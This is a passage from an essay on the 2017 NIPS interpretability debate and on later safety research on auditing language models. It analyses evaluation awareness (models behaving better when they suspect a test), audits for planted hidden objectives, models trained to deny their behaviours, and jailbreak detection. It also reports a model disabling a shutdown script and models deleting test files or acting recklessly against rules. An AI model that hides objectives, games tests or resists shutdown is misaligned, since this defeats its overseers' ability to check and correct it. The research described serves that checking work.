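If Greydanus was right that more than 3,000 people attended the symposium, it drew over a third of the conference, even though other symposia were held at the same time. *NIPS 2017 Notes* (Abel, 2017) recorded 8,000 registrations, up from 5,000 the year before. Abel went to a symposium on deep reinforcement learning, and Greydanus described another, on kinds of intelligence, as sparsely attended. But the programme ran from two in the afternoon until at least eight, and nobody seems to have counted how many people were there for the debate.

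First-hand accounts are scarce. datapythonista remarked on the excitement. Greydanus listed Caruana among the people whose views had struck him that week, but because of Caruana's concern about racial bias in tools such as COMPAS, not because of the debate. There is no sign that the audience voted. The NeurIPS (2017) listing of the debate gives no result, and the NIPS symposium page doesn't mention a vote.

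Journalists were more interested in the quarrel over alchemy. Peng's article covered LeCun's first reply and the exchange that followed. Rahimi answered six hours later in a softer tone, explaining that the rigour he wanted was "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun agreed that simple theorems are good but thought there might not be any specific to neural networks, just as there is no general formula for how three bodies move under one another's gravity. Peng also treated the black-box problem as part of Rahimi's complaint. A reader who relied on this article to follow the conference would have taken interpretability for a side issue in an argument about theory. The alchemy quarrel was also easier to report because LeCun and Rahimi had replied in writing, so anyone could quote them.

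Interpretability itself got some attention in the press. In Axios' *The biggest AI stories of 2017*, nine people named the most important AI story of the year. Been Kim, who worked on interpretability, chose the "overwhelming interest" in it, citing the number of events, including her own tutorial and the NIPS symposium. None of the other eight chose interpretability.

### Research debt

datapythonista thought the speakers had left out something important. Earlier that year Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who were both at Google, had written about research debt. They took the name from technical debt, the extra work that programmers make for themselves later by writing messy code to save time now. Olah and Carter mostly meant the effort of learning a field whose ideas researchers have explained badly. datapythonista used the term more broadly, to argue that researchers who don't understand today's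 results will struggle to improve on them. He didn't expect deep learning to get much better if researchers kept trying random things to gain a little accuracy.

That forecast was wrong. Deep learning improved enormously over the following years, largely because companies trained bigger networks on more data, and nobody could interpret those networks either.

But researchers at the same conference presented examples of the problem that worried him. Abel describes a talk by Joelle Pineau about experiments comparing two algorithms on a single task. Either algorithm could beat the other by a statistically significant margin, depending on the random seed, a number that determines the program's random choices, so anyone who built on the winner might have been relying on a chance result.

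RBC Borealis (2017), a Canadian bank's AI lab, picked out *Train longer, generalize better*, a paper that corrected a different mistake. Several studies had found that networks do worse on new data if they learn from large batches of examples. Those studies had let every network go through the data equally often, so the networks with large batches had adjusted their parameters fewer times. The paper showed that giving these networks as many adjustments as the others could close the gap.

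In both examples, researchers had misunderstood training, and others found the problem through careful experiments, without interpreting a model. The examples therefore support Rahimi more than Caruana. LeCun could also accept the point about research debt without changing his mind, because it concerns how fast the field advances rather than whether a hospital can rely on a model.

### Costly data and costly mistakes

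The most useful response came from a statistician who blogged about the debate. He argued that the need for interpretability depends on how hard it is to get new data. In the fields he cared about, getting new data is expensive, harms people or is practically impossible. He thought that people in those fields can't check whether a prediction makes sense unless they can interpret the model. He saw no need for interpretability where data are free and almost unlimited, as in the board game Go.

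Go was a topical example because DeepMind had recently published AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game without human examples, and during the conference it released a version that also played chess and shogi. Such a program needs only computing power to play millions of games against itself. The rules stay the same, so test games resemble real ones, and a mistake loses only a game. With pneumonia patients, each new case requires a sick person, hospitals change how they treat people, and a mistake can kill. Simard and colleagues had made nearly the same distinction when they said machine teaching was unnecessary for tasks with plenty of labelled data.

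The Go program KataGo plays better than any human, but it had played millions of games against itself without correcting a weakness. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games with a strategy that a strong amateur could copy. The researchers found the weakness by testing KataGo against an opponent built to beat it, so LeCun could also fairly cite the case in support of testing.

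The statistician also wished the debate had discussed losses, meaning how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose two models each make 30 mistakes on 1,000 pneumonia patients. The first keeps 30 people in hospital who would have been fine at home. The second keeps 20 such people in hospital and sends home 10 others who die. Both models are 97% accurate, but no hospital would consider them equally good. This is a good objection to LeCun's reported choice between a model with 99% accuracy and one with 90%, which treats all mistakes alike. It doesn't show that models need to be interpretable, because a tester could count each death as, say, 1,000 needless admissions and rescore both models.

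He wanted statisticians to help machine learning researchers with problems like these, and he suggested, among other things, building on a method for correcting unrepresentative surveys. Pollsters who use it estimate opinion separately in each group, then weight each group by its share of the population. A hospital could apply the same idea to a model's test score. Suppose the model is wrong for 2% of younger patients and 12% of older ones, and 90% of the test patients were younger. The measured error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. If half of the hospital's patients are older, it should expect an error rate of 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7%.

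Reweighting takes little effort and can be done without understanding the model, but someone has to know which groups matter and have test cases from each. It could not have corrected the pneumonia model, because the records contained no asthma patients treated at home.

### Arguing from a Twitter thread

The statistician had only the Twitter thread to go on, and he started from a screenshot of one post about deaths in drug trials. He took LeCun's argument, as the thread summarised it, as a sign that companies may not be using experimental design properly, which is a lot to infer from someone else's paraphrase of one remark. He also listed what was missing, but he could only know what was missing from the summary, and the speakers may have discussed losses at length.

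His readers argued about the paraphrase. One used it to complain about drug companies and weak regulators. Another partly defended the remark, because trials do carry risks and some patients who die would have lived without the drug, and doubted that LeCun literally meant that trials work by killing people. Only the commenter who corrected the summary brought the discussion closer to the debate, and the link to a recording came at the end.

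The statistician also objected strongly to the debate's all-male line-up. He called on scientific bodies to stop endorsing all-male panels, then discovered that he was due to speak in an all-male session himself, at a Bayesian statistics conference. He decided he would probably still speak, and that organisers should have to give a strong justification for such sessions. One of that session's organisers replied that they had approached as many women as men, but that the women were already committed to other sessions and some people they asked had suggested male co-authors.

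The criticism is fair for the debate but not for the whole symposium. NeurIPS (2017) lists five members of the other panel, three of them women. According to Abel, 90% of authors at the conference were men, and at that rate four speakers chosen at random would all be men about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). But organisers don't choose speakers at random, and here they had well-qualified women on the same programme.

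### AI safety researchers and later citations

Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind who had reported LeCun's remarks in 2015, wrote at the end of December that she had enjoyed the debate but found it somewhat sloppy. She classed it, along with fairness and security, as near-term safety, separate from the long-term problem of keeping very capable AI under control.

Others in the field were already interested in interpretability. Dario Amodei, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, gave a talk at a workshop on transparent and interpretable machine learning in safety-critical environments. The conference listed the talk only as *Invited talk 6* (2017).

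Few other comments from safety researchers survive, partly because they had few places to discuss such debates in public. The Alignment Newsletter, which summarised research in the field, began in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum opened later that year. In 2019 people on a related forum discussed LeCun at length, after he had argued with the computer scientist Stuart Russell over whether advanced AI would seek power. One commenter traced LeCun's attitude to the preference for experiment over theory he had shown in his quarrel with Rahimi. The commenter feared that LeCun was right about how to make AI more capable, but thought this would be poor evidence that he was right about how to make it safe.

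*Machine Learning Interpretability*, a 2019 survey of the field by Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso, lists the symposium among 14 events or series of events that reflect growing interest in the subject. Only three of them began before 2017. Quotations from the debate itself seem to be rare. One exception is Barry and Charpentier's article on insurance, which quotes LeCun's line about 99% accuracy and appeared more than four years after the debate.

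### What Caruana and Simard did next

Simard continued to work on machine teaching. In 2020 he, Gonzalo Ramos and other colleagues described how subject experts with no training in machine learning could build models by teaching them.

Caruana continued to argue against black boxes in medicine. For his 2018 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, he promised a film of what a deep network learns as it trains and then begins to overfit, or memorise its training examples. The talk was part of a workshop on audio, speech and language, where additive models are much less useful than on hospital records.

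In 2019 he and colleagues at Microsoft also released InterpretML, free software for training additive models like the one for pneumonia. Another tool he helped to develop, GAM Changer, lets a doctor redraw part of a curve on the screen and see how the predictions change. In 2020 he and several colleagues introduced neural additive models, in which a separate small neural network learns the curve for each input. One of those colleagues was Hinton, who had told Wired two years earlier that a legal requirement for AI systems to explain themselves would be a disaster, but had not objected to readable models.

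By 2023 Caruana was working on flaws that readers overlook. He, Benjamin Lengerich and others gave a large language model the graphs from additive models and asked it to point out anything that conflicted with medical knowledge. They found it remarkably good at this. Although the language model is a black box, a doctor can look at the same graph and decide whether its objection makes sense. The asthma curve would be a poor test of the method, because the language model's training data probably includes many discussions of that case.

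## How safety research extended the argument against relying on tests

Caruana argued that a model can pass its tests and still have learned something dangerous. Researchers in safety-motivated interpretability, who study how models work to find or prevent dangerous behaviour by advanced AI, make a stronger version of this argument. There is no sign that they took it from the debate.

The pneumonia model applied the same rule to every patient, and the held-out test missed the fault because the test records shared it. Testing a capable language model poses a further problem, because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably in a test.

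### Why more tests may not help

Suppose a model never does anything harmful when it classifies a situation as a test, and otherwise does something harmful 2% of the time. It classifies 95% of test cases and 1% of ordinary conversations as tests. Testers will measure a failure rate of 5% × 2% = 0.1%. In ordinary use the rate will be 99% × 2%, or almost 2%, about twenty times as high. Running 100,000 tests instead of 1,000 would measure the 0.1% rate more precisely but would not reveal the higher rate in ordinary use.

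This is distribution shift, since tests differ from real use in a way that affects the model. LeCun could reply that people should make their tests more like real use, which has worked before. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, without reading the software. But that software relied on a few simple signs, such as a steering wheel that nobody was turning, and driving on a road removed them all at once. A language model may react to any implausible detail in an invented scenario. Testers also can't put it in charge of a real power station to find out whether it would do harm.

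### Olah's reasons

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave an early account of what interpretability could do about this in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, published on 1 November 2019. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Olah was then leading an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger stressed that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views, though Olah thanked him for it in the comments.

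Olah considered auditing the most important reason. Developers can examine what a model has learned before releasing it, and ideally throughout development. If they find something dangerous, they can discard the model and try again. Olah's team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without seeing the images that the network gets wrong. A held-out test could easily miss that fault, because few photographs show both animals.

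Olah also hoped that researchers who understood their models would design them deliberately instead of by trial and error. He compared the field to people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood, and who don't realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. Once they have seen someone analyse a structure properly, they will notice when nobody has done it. This is close to Rahimi's complaint about alchemy, except that Olah wanted people to understand the trained model as well as the training.

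His third reason was that people could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, much as teachers ask pupils to show their working. Olah and his co-authors had already recognized the danger that a model trained to look right to the people inspecting it may learn to fool them.

Lastly, Olah suggested that people could use a model as a microscope, studying what it has learned and acting on that knowledge themselves instead of letting the model act. The symposium's organisers had proposed something similar for the model that predicts crime. Olah didn't expect this approach to compete with AI systems that act on their own.

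Hubinger added that auditing works unless the model is trying to deceive the tools. This exception is important because the stronger argument against tests concerns models that might do that. Olah also expected models to form clearer concepts as they improved, up to about human level, and then to start using concepts that people don't have, which would make them harder to interpret again.

### Amodei's second test set

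Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that watching how a model behaves is an unreliable way to find deceit, because the model would be hiding it. He compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may teach you something from how they answer but isn't a method you would rely on.

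His favoured method is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal features and computations. In a footnote he says it should serve as the test set for a model's good behaviour, with ordinary safety training as the training set. Just as the bank's classifier might have memorised its old loans, a model can do well in safety training for the wrong reason, since developers who reward good behaviour may also be rewarding behaviour that only looks good. Inspecting the model's internals provides an independent check as long as the developers don't use it in training.

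Amodei concludes that developers should be very hesitant to train an important model on what the interpretability tools report, and that they shouldn't consult the tools too often while deciding how to change the training. A team that retrains until the readings look clean has the same problem as a team that tries 50 models and reports only the ones that passed. The first recommendation conflicts with Olah's idea of feedback on process. Amodei's caution seems right for a final check on a powerful model, because once developers have trained against their only independent evidence, they can't make it independent again.

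By this comparison, Amodei is also closer to LeCun than he might appear. He wants another test, though one that examines the model's internals. He doesn't ask people to follow every step of the model's reasoning, which Lipton's strictest sense of transparency would require.

Amodei acknowledged that nobody had solid evidence of AI systems deceiving people or seeking power in real-world situations, and wrote that he could sympathise with people who found the theoretical arguments unconvincing. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of convincing evidence. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that the company would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, so he had a stake in promoting it.

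### Looking for planted flaws

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a flaw themselves, as in Olah's game. Amodei describes one such experiment at Anthropic, which Samuel Marks and colleagues reported in 2025 in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. A "red team" gave a model a flaw, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. Amodei writes that multiple blue teams succeeded and some made productive use of interpretability tools. The experiment showed that such tools can help, but it is weaker evidence that anyone needs them, since he credits only some of the teams with using them productively.

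In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to admit to its behaviour, using a more effective method on half of each group.

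Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. It investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and finished every investigation with ten guesses. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any of the ten was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write varied passages, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The five tools that read or altered the model's internal activations did less well. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the auditor's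 overall success rate to 22.3%.

These results favour LeCun, because the auditor did best when it only looked at what the models wrote. They may understate what the internal tools can do, since the auditor sometimes neglected a tool or failed to turn its evidence into a guess. The data scientists who misread the graphs of additive models had similar trouble. But in practice, an audit is limited by how well the available auditors can use their tools.

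A developer probably can't learn much from the success rates about the chance of finding a real flaw. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on the half of the models that had learned from documents, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the other, equal-sized half. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training comes from neither source and could be harder to find. The auditor also knew that every model had something wrong with it. A developer with a new model doesn't know that, and if nine out of ten guesses were wrong, all nine would be false alarms.

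Another reason not to apply the result to the stronger argument against tests is that Sheshadri and colleagues' models still displayed their behaviour when the researchers put them in suitable situations, even though they had learned to deny it. Black-box tools therefore had behaviour to detect. The benchmark doesn't measure how well either kind of tool would work on a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

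### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, became hard to ignore with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on testing the model, notes that people who crash-test cars don't have this problem. In about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor, the model refused or pointed out that something about the situation looked suspicious.

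Outside testers saw the same thing. In scenarios designed by the UK AI Security Institute, the model remarked without prompting that it was in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models to sort tests from real use, the new model did no better than its predecessors, so it apparently wasn't better at recognising tests, even though it brought them up more often. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found very little deception but couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness was part of the reason.

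Discarding every test that the model identified as a test can leave very little evidence. On one set of 100 invented scenarios that offered the model a chance to misbehave, it wrote that it suspected a test more than 80% of the time and never took a harmful action. Fewer than 20 cases would remain, and even 20 cases without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 14%. Discarding these tests also doesn't solve the problem if a model can recognise a test without saying so.

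So Anthropic examined the internals of Sonnet 4.5, in what it believed was the first such audit of a leading language model before release. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent another network's activations as a small number of active features, in the hope that each has a clear meaning. They compared an early version of the model with the final one to see which features had become more active. On the invented scenarios, the feature whose activity had increased most was labelled "fake or suspicious content". The features' activity had hardly changed on ordinary documents.

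They then tried to find out whether such features affected what the model did. At each point in a text, part of the network's state is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers looked for a direction v in those numbers that seemed to represent the idea of a test or a fiction. Some directions came from the autoencoder. Others came from pairs of sentences, for example by taking the numbers for "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracting the numbers for "The following is a real scenario". While the model was working, they replaced h with

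h − c·v

where c sets how strongly they suppress the idea. This resembles testing the pneumonia model by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record. A language model has no column marked "test" that an outsider can change, because it infers this from the whole situation. The change has to happen inside the model.

| Scenarios | Model said it suspected a test | Harmful actions, normal model | Harmful actions, idea of a test suppressed |
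|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100) | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

As a check, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features on the first set of scenarios, and the model still took no harmful actions, so interference alone did not explain the increase. The increase was also fairly small. Without any interference, Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11% of the same scenarios and in more than 40% of the sabotage scenarios. In the scenarios about financial crime, the new model seldom mentioned a test and behaved well anyway. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for only part of the improvement over earlier models, which seems a fair reading of these numbers.

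The experiment has weaknesses, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. A direction that seems to represent tests may also represent something about ethics, in which case suppressing it would make the model behave worse for that reason. The interference may also have impaired the model's reasoning. The researchers chose the strength of the interference by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that didn't make the model incoherent. In an early version of the model, without interference, the same features were only weakly related to whether it misbehaved.

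Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to deceive anyone. When the researchers suppressed the idea of a test, the model mostly became more willing to follow harmful instructions, and it didn't start pursuing goals of its own. They suggested that noticing a test may remind the model of its principles. That would be less sinister than deceit, but the test results would still be misleading, because the model would behave better when it noticed a test.

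After the audit, Anthropic's researchers recommended making internal audits a standard part of safety evaluations before release. But they also wrote that understanding a model's behaviour in contrived tests, even perfectly, wouldn't be enough. They wanted better tests that would let them see it act normally in fully realistic situations.

### The 2026 models

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with a new tool that describes a network's activations in words. The researchers removed conversations that openly mentioned testing and looked at each of the model's turns in the rest. They found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns, mostly where the model had said nothing about it, and couldn't classify another 9.4%. They found it in only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) from real programming work inside the company.

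This comparison is good evidence that the model distinguishes tests from real use to some extent. Subject matter may explain part of the gap, because the tests included dramatic, high-stakes situations and the programming work was mostly routine. Anthropic warned that the rate of false suspicion might be higher in real situations where more is at stake.

In an early version of the model, suppressing the idea of a test again modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly helping people with harmful requests. It had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

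The tools also disagreed. The researchers built a second detector from pairs of prompts, but its readings were noisy and only weakly related to the verbal descriptions. In one training session, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify test files. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned someone grading the work, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for this. Anthropic trusted the descriptions because they recurred over so much of the text, and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the right feature. Anthropic may be right, but without an independent check, a fluent description of a model's "thoughts" is a post-hoc explanation like any other, and people may believe it because it reads well.

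Later reports suggest that the problem persists. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant evaluation awareness, which it didn't always put into words, and that when the model took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, its internals indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules. A transcript can show that a model deleted something it shouldn't have, but it may not show whether the model made a mistake or disregarded a rule, which call for different remedies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

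The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as the widely available Claude Fable 5.2. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined conversations from the automated audits, and a judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the awareness to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly earlier models. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 7.6% from April, which counted single turns and used a different method.

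cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company reported these scores with little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. The criticism is a good one. A score of 6 says that the suspicion of a test influenced a choice, but not whether the model would otherwise have chosen something worse. Anthropic had estimated this for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview by suppressing the idea of a test and counting what changed. For all its flaws, that experiment comes closer to what someone deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know.

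## Arguments safety research dropped, and the demand that interpretability prove useful

Safety researchers strengthened Caruana's argument that tests can miss what a model has learned, but they have relied much less on the other arguments people made for interpretability around 2017. One was that doctors wouldn't use a model they couldn't understand, and another was that banks and courts owe reasons to the people they make decisions about. Some also wanted developers to build models that people can read.

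*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a review of the field by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. It discusses using interpretability to monitor and audit AI systems for unsafe thinking, control what they do and predict how they will behave. These newer aims would mainly help people who build or inspect AI systems, and would benefit a patient or a loan applicant only indirectly.

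### Who the explanation is for

In the pneumonia project, a doctor could object to a graph labelled "asthma". In safety research, the person reading an explanation is usually a developer or an auditor who needs to decide whether a model is fit to release, rather than to be reassured about it. If a model might be deceiving people, an explanation that makes users trust it more could do harm. Lipton had already called trust a poor foundation for the field, and the possibility of deception strengthens that objection.

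The models had also changed by the time most safety researchers took up interpretability. Companies had large networks that did things no readable model could do. Rudin's advice to build a readable model instead is of little use to someone who has to inspect an existing network.

The field's history also helps explain why safety research dropped some arguments. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe pointed out that "mechanistic interpretability" sometimes means a kind of method and sometimes a community. Many members of that community came to the subject through AI safety, while researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models for years under other names. The newcomers mostly started from a different problem and left the case for giving people reasons to lawyers and fairness researchers, without refuting it. That case is as strong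 as it was in 2017, and European law now partly requires that people be given reasons.

Some research still considers the user. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, introduces its vision with the example of a general practitioner who enters a patient's symptoms into an AI system. It suggests that people could question and edit models in ordinary language, since researchers still struggle to turn a network's activations into concepts that people understand. This resembles Simard's idea of teachers who correct a model without being experts in machine learning.

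### Readable networks and their price

Researchers at OpenAI have partly revived the idea of building models that people can read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights at each training step and setting most to zero. A weight sets the strength of a connection inside the network, so setting it to zero removes the connection. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, which left each neuron with only a few connections to trace.

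The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task with the rest of the network frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another registers its type, and a later component copies the type to the end of the text. When the researchers disabled only the circuits, the models did badly at the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

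Another circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, shows how reading a network can reveal a fault. The model estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging its count of opening brackets over all the text so far. In a made-up example, two opening brackets in 10 words average 0.2 and one in 20 words averages 0.05, but two in 100 words average only 0.02. The model's estimate can therefore be lower for a long nested list than for a short flat one. The researchers predicted that the model would get long lists wrong, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Tests on short lists alone would have missed this fault, and the circuit gave the researchers a reason to try long ones.

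Removing more weights from a model of a given size makes it easier to read but worse at predicting code. Larger models ease this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, had about 117 million weights. The researchers also think sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities" because they are so inefficient to train and run. They interpreted the circuits for only three tasks by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

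A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. This makes them easier to understand but does not improve their capabilities.

Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with extra layers that translate between the two, so that people could read the sparse model to learn what the ordinary one is doing. Their results are preliminary. If the method works, it will be closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a model readable by design, and users will have to check that the sparse model does what the ordinary one does.

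### Testing the tools

LeCun wanted people to judge a model by its test results, whether or not they understood it. Some researchers later applied much the same standard to interpretability itself, though there is no sign that they got the idea from him. They asked what interpretability tools could do that simpler methods couldn't do as well.

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos made an early version of this complaint in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), which argued that researchers relied too much on intuition and striking pictures. For example, a neuron that responds only to cats looks meaningful, so people tend to assume that the network depends on it. In related experiments the same year, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to have far fewer such neurons and found that accuracy hardly suffered and sometimes improved. The neurons easiest to interpret were therefore a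 poor guide to how the networks worked. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to state hypotheses that experiments could disprove.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie applied the complaint to safety research in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He reviewed the ways interpretability was supposed to make AI safer and argued that almost all of them were unconvincing or that other methods would work better. He thought auditing a model for deception with interpretability was out of reach. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 two years later is some evidence against him, because researchers learned something about a leading model by altering its internals. But they found no deception, and their experiment couldn't show that they would have found it if it had been there.

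In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more direct test of sparse autoencoders, a method their team had put a lot of work into. They reasoned that if the method was ever going to help with ambitious goals, it should already help with some practical task. They tested it on detecting when a user is asking a language model for something harmful.

They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to many of the harmful prompts. A jailbreak is text designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also disguised harmless prompts as harmful ones, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous-looking request contained. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that weren't in the training data.

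The simplest detector was a linear probe. It takes h, the numbers that make up the network's state at one layer, and computes

score = w·h + b

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that harmful prompts get high scores. The rival detectors used only one or a few of a sparse autoencoder's features. The researchers expected the rivals to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

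Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts, with a nearly perfect AUC of 0.999. A single autoencoder feature couldn't properly classify even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders were also losing information. An autoencoder rebuilds the network's original numbers from its features, and a linear probe trained on the rebuilt numbers scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the originals. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the problem came from this loss. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have struggled.

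According to Krakovna's account of the 2015 symposium in Montreal, two years before the debate, LeCun thought that interpretability's main advantage was robustness and that researchers could get robustness in another way. He was right on this task, because the winning detector works without anyone understanding what the network's internal state means. The detector does read that state, though, so it is not a black-box test.

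The results also give some support to Caruana's position. An early version of the experiment drew its harmless prompts from one collection and its harmful prompts from another. The researchers found that one of the autoencoder features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. A detector could have learned that questions are safe, and a held-out test on prompts from the same two collections would have confirmed it, just as the hospital records confirmed the asthma rule. The researchers corrected the data before training the final detectors, so the autoencoder contributed to the success of the linear probe that outperformed it.

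Even this advantage may not be special to sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could spot accidental patterns and poor data about as well. They report in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that a sparse autoencoder several times seemed to have an advantage, but each time it disappeared once they had worked hard enough on the simpler method. They had wanted the autoencoders to win, which makes the result more convincing. Their result isn't fully independent of DeepMind's, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Smith and colleagues mention an Anthropic study in which autoencoders had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology.

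All these comparisons need labelled examples. These are easy enough to get for harmful prompts, but nobody has a collection of real cases in which an advanced model secretly deceived its developers. A method that performs worse than a linear probe when labels exist might still help find something nobody thought to label. Smith and colleagues accept this, and still like autoencoders for exploring strange behaviour. But they decided to give research on improving autoencoders a lower priority, because such a large investment made sense only if the method was going to transform the field.

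### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

In May 2025, soon after Amodei's essay, Nanda published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda led the DeepMind team and had done as much as anyone to popularise mechanistic interpretability. He argued that neither interpretability nor black-box methods were likely to make people highly confident that a very capable model wasn't deceiving them. Existing tools leave part of a network unexplained, so finding no sign of deception doesn't show that there is none. He recommended using interpretability as one of several layers of protection.

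An interpretability tool can be less accurate than behavioural tests and still be useful if it catches models the tests miss. Suppose the tests miss 20% of deceptive models and the tool misses 40%. If the two fail independently, only 8% of deceptive models will get past both. But if every model that gets past the tests also gets past the tool, adding the tool achieves nothing. Comparing the two methods' scores doesn't show which case applies, and a developer who already runs the tests needs to know that.

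The team set out its new approach that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They write that they have given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks because progress had disappointed them. They also saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough to use at the frontier. They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and find a "proxy task" that stands in for it and can be measured on today's models, such as uncovering a hidden goal that other researchers have planted. Then they try the simplest methods first, whether or not these involve looking inside the model.

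One of their cases involved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was working through maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the instructions to say that the shutdown took priority, the model complied every time, so they never needed to examine its internals.

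Nanda and colleagues criticize their own earlier work. For much of 2024, they measured progress on sparse autoencoders by how accurately a few active features could rebuild a network's activations. This number improved, but they couldn't say what a given improvement would allow anyone to do. They think people should judge even the most ambitious research by whether it helps with tasks.

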